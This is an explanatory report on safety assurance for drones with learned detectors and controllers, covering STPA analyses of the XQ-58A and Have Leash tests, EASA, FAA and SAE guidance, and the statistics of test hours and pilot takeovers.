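| The controller does not give it when needed | The battery is low and the pad is clear, but a false detection keeps the drone in the air | Someone is underneath, but the pilot trusts the detector |
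| It comes too early or too late | A participant has not yet left the pad | The drone is already too low to stop |
| It lasts too long or not long enough | Someone walks in during the descent | The pilot releases the hold before checking the planner's next command |

Finally, the analysts work out how each unsafe command could come about and what would prevent it. In *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, Bowers and Thomas give the example of an uncrewed aircraft that is about to land with little fuel. Its software estimates the crosswind from the aircraft's sideways slip at altitude and aborts the landing because the estimate is too high. This surprises the operator, who has heard that the wind on the ground is acceptable and cannot see the estimate. The operator asks for another landing, and the software aborts again while the fuel runs down. No component has failed, but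 if the crosswind estimate had been displayed, the operator would have known to override the software sooner.

### The XQ-58A's learned control agents

In July 2023, neural networks controlled the XQ-58A, an uncrewed US military jet, in flight. This was the first flight test of learned control agents on an aircraft in the US military's largest drone class. Developers had trained the agents in simulation through reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards. The agents controlled the aircraft's roll rate, throttle and load factor, which is how hard it pulls up or down.

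The test had three sets of safeguards. First, the aircraft's own computer reduced any command above a fixed limit to that limit, and disabled the agent if speed or altitude went out of bounds. Second, the developers had trained the agent to respect the limits and programmed it to disable itself if it exceeded them. Third, the test procedures let the remote pilot disable the agent at any time and required the pilot to do so if the aircraft exceeded any limit. The crew also received a briefing on unsafe behaviour to expect.

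The team applied STPA before the flight, in three sessions that took 11 days, including training. They treated the agent as a black box that could do anything at any time, the same approach as imagining a detector that always reports clear ground. Bowers and Thomas report three main findings.

The limits restricted the size of each command but did not stop dangerous combinations of commands, or a series of acceptable commands that made the aircraft swing more and more widely. Similarly, a monitor that checks each camera frame separately cannot detect a label that keeps changing from one frame to the next.

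The team also could not easily change the speed and altitude at which the aircraft disabled the agent, so it could not test this protection without flying to the real limits. A drone team can avoid this problem with an adjustable geofence, by setting a temporary boundary 50 metres inside the real one and flying into it.

The last finding was that the remote pilot had no direct indication of what the agent was doing. The display showed when "autonomy mode" was on, but the agent was not always in control in that mode. A pilot who is unsure whether the agent is flying may take over too late or not at all.

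Bowers and Thomas call the three sets of safeguards "effective but imperfect". Because the design was already fixed, the team had to use test procedures to work around some problems, and Bowers and Thomas describe these procedures as heavy-handed. They recommend using STPA during design instead. They do not compare STPA with another method, so their findings show that it can uncover gaps but not how many it misses.

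The XQ-58A flights tested learned control, not learned perception. When a control agent makes a dangerous mistake, the aircraft soon rolls, dives or changes speed, and ordinary sensors can measure this. But a drone descending steadily towards a person its detector has missed has a normal speed, height and attitude. The XQ-58A's safeguards are therefore a good model for containing an aircraft and disconnecting its software, but they do not reveal that the detector has missed a person.

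### A neural network with a safety filter

Hobbs and colleagues applied STPA to "Have Leash", a hypothetical test in which a neural network flies one aircraft into formation with another. A safety pilot on board can take over at any time. A runtime assurance system keeps the aircraft inside a geofence and away from the other aircraft, and a separate monitor returns control to the pilot if the aircraft exceeds a limit on speed, roll or another flight parameter.

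The runtime assurance system works as a filter. Instead of waiting until the last safe moment and then replacing the network, it changes each command as little as possible to keep the aircraft safe. In simplified form, the command has to satisfy:

rate of change of h + α × h ≥ 0

Here h is the remaining margin, such as the distance to the geofence, and α sets how quickly the aircraft may use it up. If α is 0.5 per second, an aircraft 20 metres from the boundary may approach it at up to 10 m/s, and one 4 metres away at up to 2 m/s. If the network's command already meets the condition, the filter does not change it.

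The analysis shows that such protections can easily share a fault. The network, the filter and the separate monitor all use the same position reports, and Hobbs and colleagues list a satellite navigation dropout as a possible cause of both a collision and a departure from the permitted airspace. The safety pilot also receives the position reports but can see the other aircraft through the window. A remote pilot who depends on the same navigation data and a video link has less independent information.

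Hobbs and colleagues require the filter, if it fails, to alert the safety pilot and hand over control automatically. This is reasonable when the pilot is sitting at the controls. The safety pilot of a small drone may need several seconds to respond, so the drone should hold position before handing over control.

The analysis also assumes a form of the third premise, that the pilots or ground crew will detect any conditions the team has not planned for. STPA can help a team find such an assumption, but it cannot make the crew better at noticing those conditions. Hobbs and colleagues were using their results to build a safety case for the controller, but the test was hypothetical, so they had no flight results to support the case.

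### What current guidance asks of the learned component

EASA, the FAA and industry committees are also working out what evidence to require for learned components. EASA sorts AI systems into four levels according to the role of the human user. At Level 0, AI gathers or analyses information with no direct user and no link to decisions. At Level 1 it assists a person, at Level 2 it acts under human oversight, and at Level 3 it acts with little or no human intervention during the operation. By these definitions, a detector is at Level 0 if the team only records its output, Level 1 if it advises the pilot, and Level 2 if it steers the drone while a safety pilot stands by.

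In its guidance, EASA asks developers to define the conditions in which the system should work, choose and label representative data, and test how well the system handles unusual inputs. Developers also have to control changes and monitor performance in service. For a person detector, they would need to specify heights, camera angles, lighting and body positions, then measure missed detections across all of them.

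EASA wants the amount of evidence to match both the risk and how much people rely on the system. This supports the five-premise argument, because a test that does not rely on its detector should need little evidence about it. But if the crew starts using the detector's display to decide whether the ground is clear, the team needs much more evidence.

EASA's concept paper of March 2024 covers Levels 1 and 2. On 10 November 2025, the agency proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI at the same levels. It planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply them to individual areas of aviation, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reports that the agency wants to encourage "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas". Flights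 over a closed field could fit that description.

EASA (2026) released a draft of the next concept paper in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning and Level 3 systems, including operations with no human user present. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA's framework gives only limited guidance on turning assumptions about an operation into evidence for its learned component. For example, a team that plans to fly "in daylight" has to decide for itself which sun angles its dataset should cover.

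The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, first published in 2024, sets out an approach but no detailed requirements for a person detector. According to an FAA presentation (2024), its principles include using existing regulation where possible and introducing AI step by step. Airways Magazine reports that the roadmap also distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. A test team should keep its detector fixed during a test series, because otherwise each flight may provide evidence about a different system.

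Unmanned Airspace reports that the FAA also planned to tell applicants to disclose their use of AI early, and that the agency planned to take a direct part in such projects. A team flying a small drone under Part 107 may never become an applicant. Even for larger aircraft, the US report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) describes uncertainty about how to certify machine learning with confidence.

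The most detailed standard for learned components is still a draft. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, are developing it jointly as ARP6983 and ED-324. A first ballot produced about 1,800 comments, according to the committee's presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), which gave a target date of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives 31 December 2026.

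The first version covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft, but only models that learn from labelled examples before use and then stay fixed. A typical person detector qualifies, but the XQ-58A's agents would not, because they used reinforcement learning. The draft also leaves out human factors, so it will not help a team show that a pilot can notice a missed detection.

The draft standard also limits how much can depend on the model. Aviation grades development rigour from level E up to level A, and the draft stops at level C. In crewed aviation, an error that could kill someone usually requires level B or A. A detector that was the only thing preventing a drone from landing on a person might therefore fall outside the standard. Developers would then have to add independent protection, as the five-premise argument already requires.

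### How many test hours are enough

A team could instead try to show that the whole aircraft is reliable by flying it for long enough. If it loses control at a constant average rate of λ times per hour, the chance of flying T hours without a loss of control is:

e^(−λT)

As with the 3/n estimate, 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below λ requires this chance to fall to 5 per cent, which happens when T is about 3/λ. Showing fewer than one loss of control per 100 hours therefore takes about 300 hours without one, and showing fewer than one per 10,000 hours takes about 30,000 hours.

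SORA allows operators to use this reasoning through "functional testing". EASA's *Means of Compliance to Special Condition Light UAS* (2022) requires 3,000 hours for SAIL III, and the UK CAA's *GM1 Article 11 Annex E* gives figures for the four lowest levels. The last column shows how long one drone flying four hours a day would take to complete the hours.

| SAIL | Hours without a failure | Time for one drone |
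|---|---|---|
| I | 30 | 8 days |
| II | 300 | 75 days |
| III | 3,000 | 2 years |
| IV | 30,000 | 21 years |

A manufacturer with a large fleet can reach the higher figures, but a small test team usually cannot. The CAA does not consider the method feasible above SAIL V. Applicants at SAIL III can use design evidence instead, for which EASA published final guidance in December 2024, according to sUAS News' *Means of compliance (MoC) for the design of UAS* (2024).

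The aircraft also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. A drone that loses control once in 100 hours on average has a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 hours without a loss of control. The chance is 37 per cent for a drone that loses control once in 300 hours, and 74 per cent for one that does so once in 1,000 hours. After a loss of control, the CAA requires the designer to find the cause. If the designer then changes the aircraft, some or all of the earlier hours may no longer count.

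Even a perfect record over 300 hours may provide little evidence about perception, because it covers losses of control, not missed people. Suppose the series includes 600 landings, with a person near the pad on 60 of them. Even if the detector finds the person every time, its miss rate could be as high as 5 per cent. The CAA requires functional tests to represent the intended operation fully, so a team that wants to rely on its detector would need far more approaches with people in varied positions, clothing and light.

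The CAA also warns that flight hours may not give an accurate picture of software, and recommends methods such as design analysis and model checking. A motor can wear out at an unpredictable time, but a fixed network gives a wrong answer whenever it receives a kind of image it can't handle. A thousand hours of flying at midday may therefore not reveal errors that occur when the sun is low.

Frequent updates make the problem worse. EASA requires the designer to fix the aircraft's configuration before the test hours begin, and later changes may require new flights. A team that flies 20 hours a week and retrains its detector every two weeks collects 40 hours with each version. Even if no loss of control occurs in those hours, the true rate could still be as high as one loss of control every 13 hours. EASA also tells designers to assume that later operators may use pilots with limited experience,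 so hours flown by a developer's best safety pilot may make the system look safer than it will be in service.

Under the CAA's guidance, an operator can also use hours in service to work toward a higher approval. For example, an operator approved at SAIL II who completes 3,000 hours without a loss of control may gain approval at SAIL III and fly over areas with ten times the population density. The operator has to show that the busier area brings no new hazards. This would be hard to show for a drone that relies on a person detector, because the detector has more chances to miss someone when more people are present, and crowds may hide people from the camera.

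Hobbs and colleagues write that testing alone might take hundreds of billions of hours to show that an autonomous controller is safe. The figure comes from a study of self-driving cars, so it is only a rough guide for aircraft, but it explains why developers turn to independent safeguards instead of waiting for enough flight hours.

### What takeovers reveal

Those safeguards make the test hours harder to interpret, because a supervised flight tests the software and the safety pilot together. Suppose the software makes a dangerous error once every 10 hours on average, and the pilot catches 29 out of 30. That leaves an average of one accident every 300 hours, so the team has a 37 per cent chance of completing 300 hours without an accident. Without the pilot, the team could expect about 30 accidents in the next 300 hours.

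In *Roles and Responsibilities for Operational Control*, Blanks, Cook and colleagues distinguish two sources of safety. Design assurance makes the aircraft safe, while operational safety assurance comes from procedures, training and human decisions. They argue that the two have to blend as automation takes over decisions people used to make. In a supervised test, much of the safety comes from the pilot. A developer who wants to remove the pilot has to show that the design can provide that safety too.

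The takeovers provide the best evidence for this, but only if the team finds out what would have happened without them. Engineers can restart a simulation just before each takeover, using the recorded positions, commands and software state, and let the software continue flying. They should repeat this with small changes in wind and timing, because a drone that narrowly misses a person in one run may hit them in the next.

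Suppose a team records 12 takeovers and no accidents in 300 hours. The accident count alone suggests a rate below one in 100 hours. Replays show that 11 of the takeovers made no difference to safety, but without the other, the drone would have hit someone. With one event in 300 hours, the 95 per cent upper limit on the accident rate for unsupervised flight is 4.74/300, or one in 63 hours. If two of the 11 replays were instead inconclusive and the team counted them as accidents to be cautious, the limit would be one in 39 hours.

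Replaying a flight in simulation is harder for perception than for control. After a takeover, the real camera follows the pilot's path, so the team has no images from the path the drone would have flown. The simulator has to create them, and they may lack the glare or shadow that caused the error. The team can get better evidence by returning to the same place in similar light, putting a dummy where the person was, and letting the drone complete the approach.

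Teams can use recordings to test a safeguard too. Hobbs and colleagues describe an earlier programme, Have Raider, in which the aircraft recorded when its automatic collision avoidance would have acted, while a safety pilot kept it clear of the other aircraft. A drone team can record its runtime monitor's decisions in the same way and compare them with the pilot's takeovers. If the pilot stopped a descent towards someone and the monitor would have let it continue, the monitor cannot yet replace the pilot.

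The team should also review approaches in which nobody took over. A detector may miss a participant lying beside the chosen landing spot, and the drone then lands safely by luck. Data from the participants' trackers can reveal these misses.
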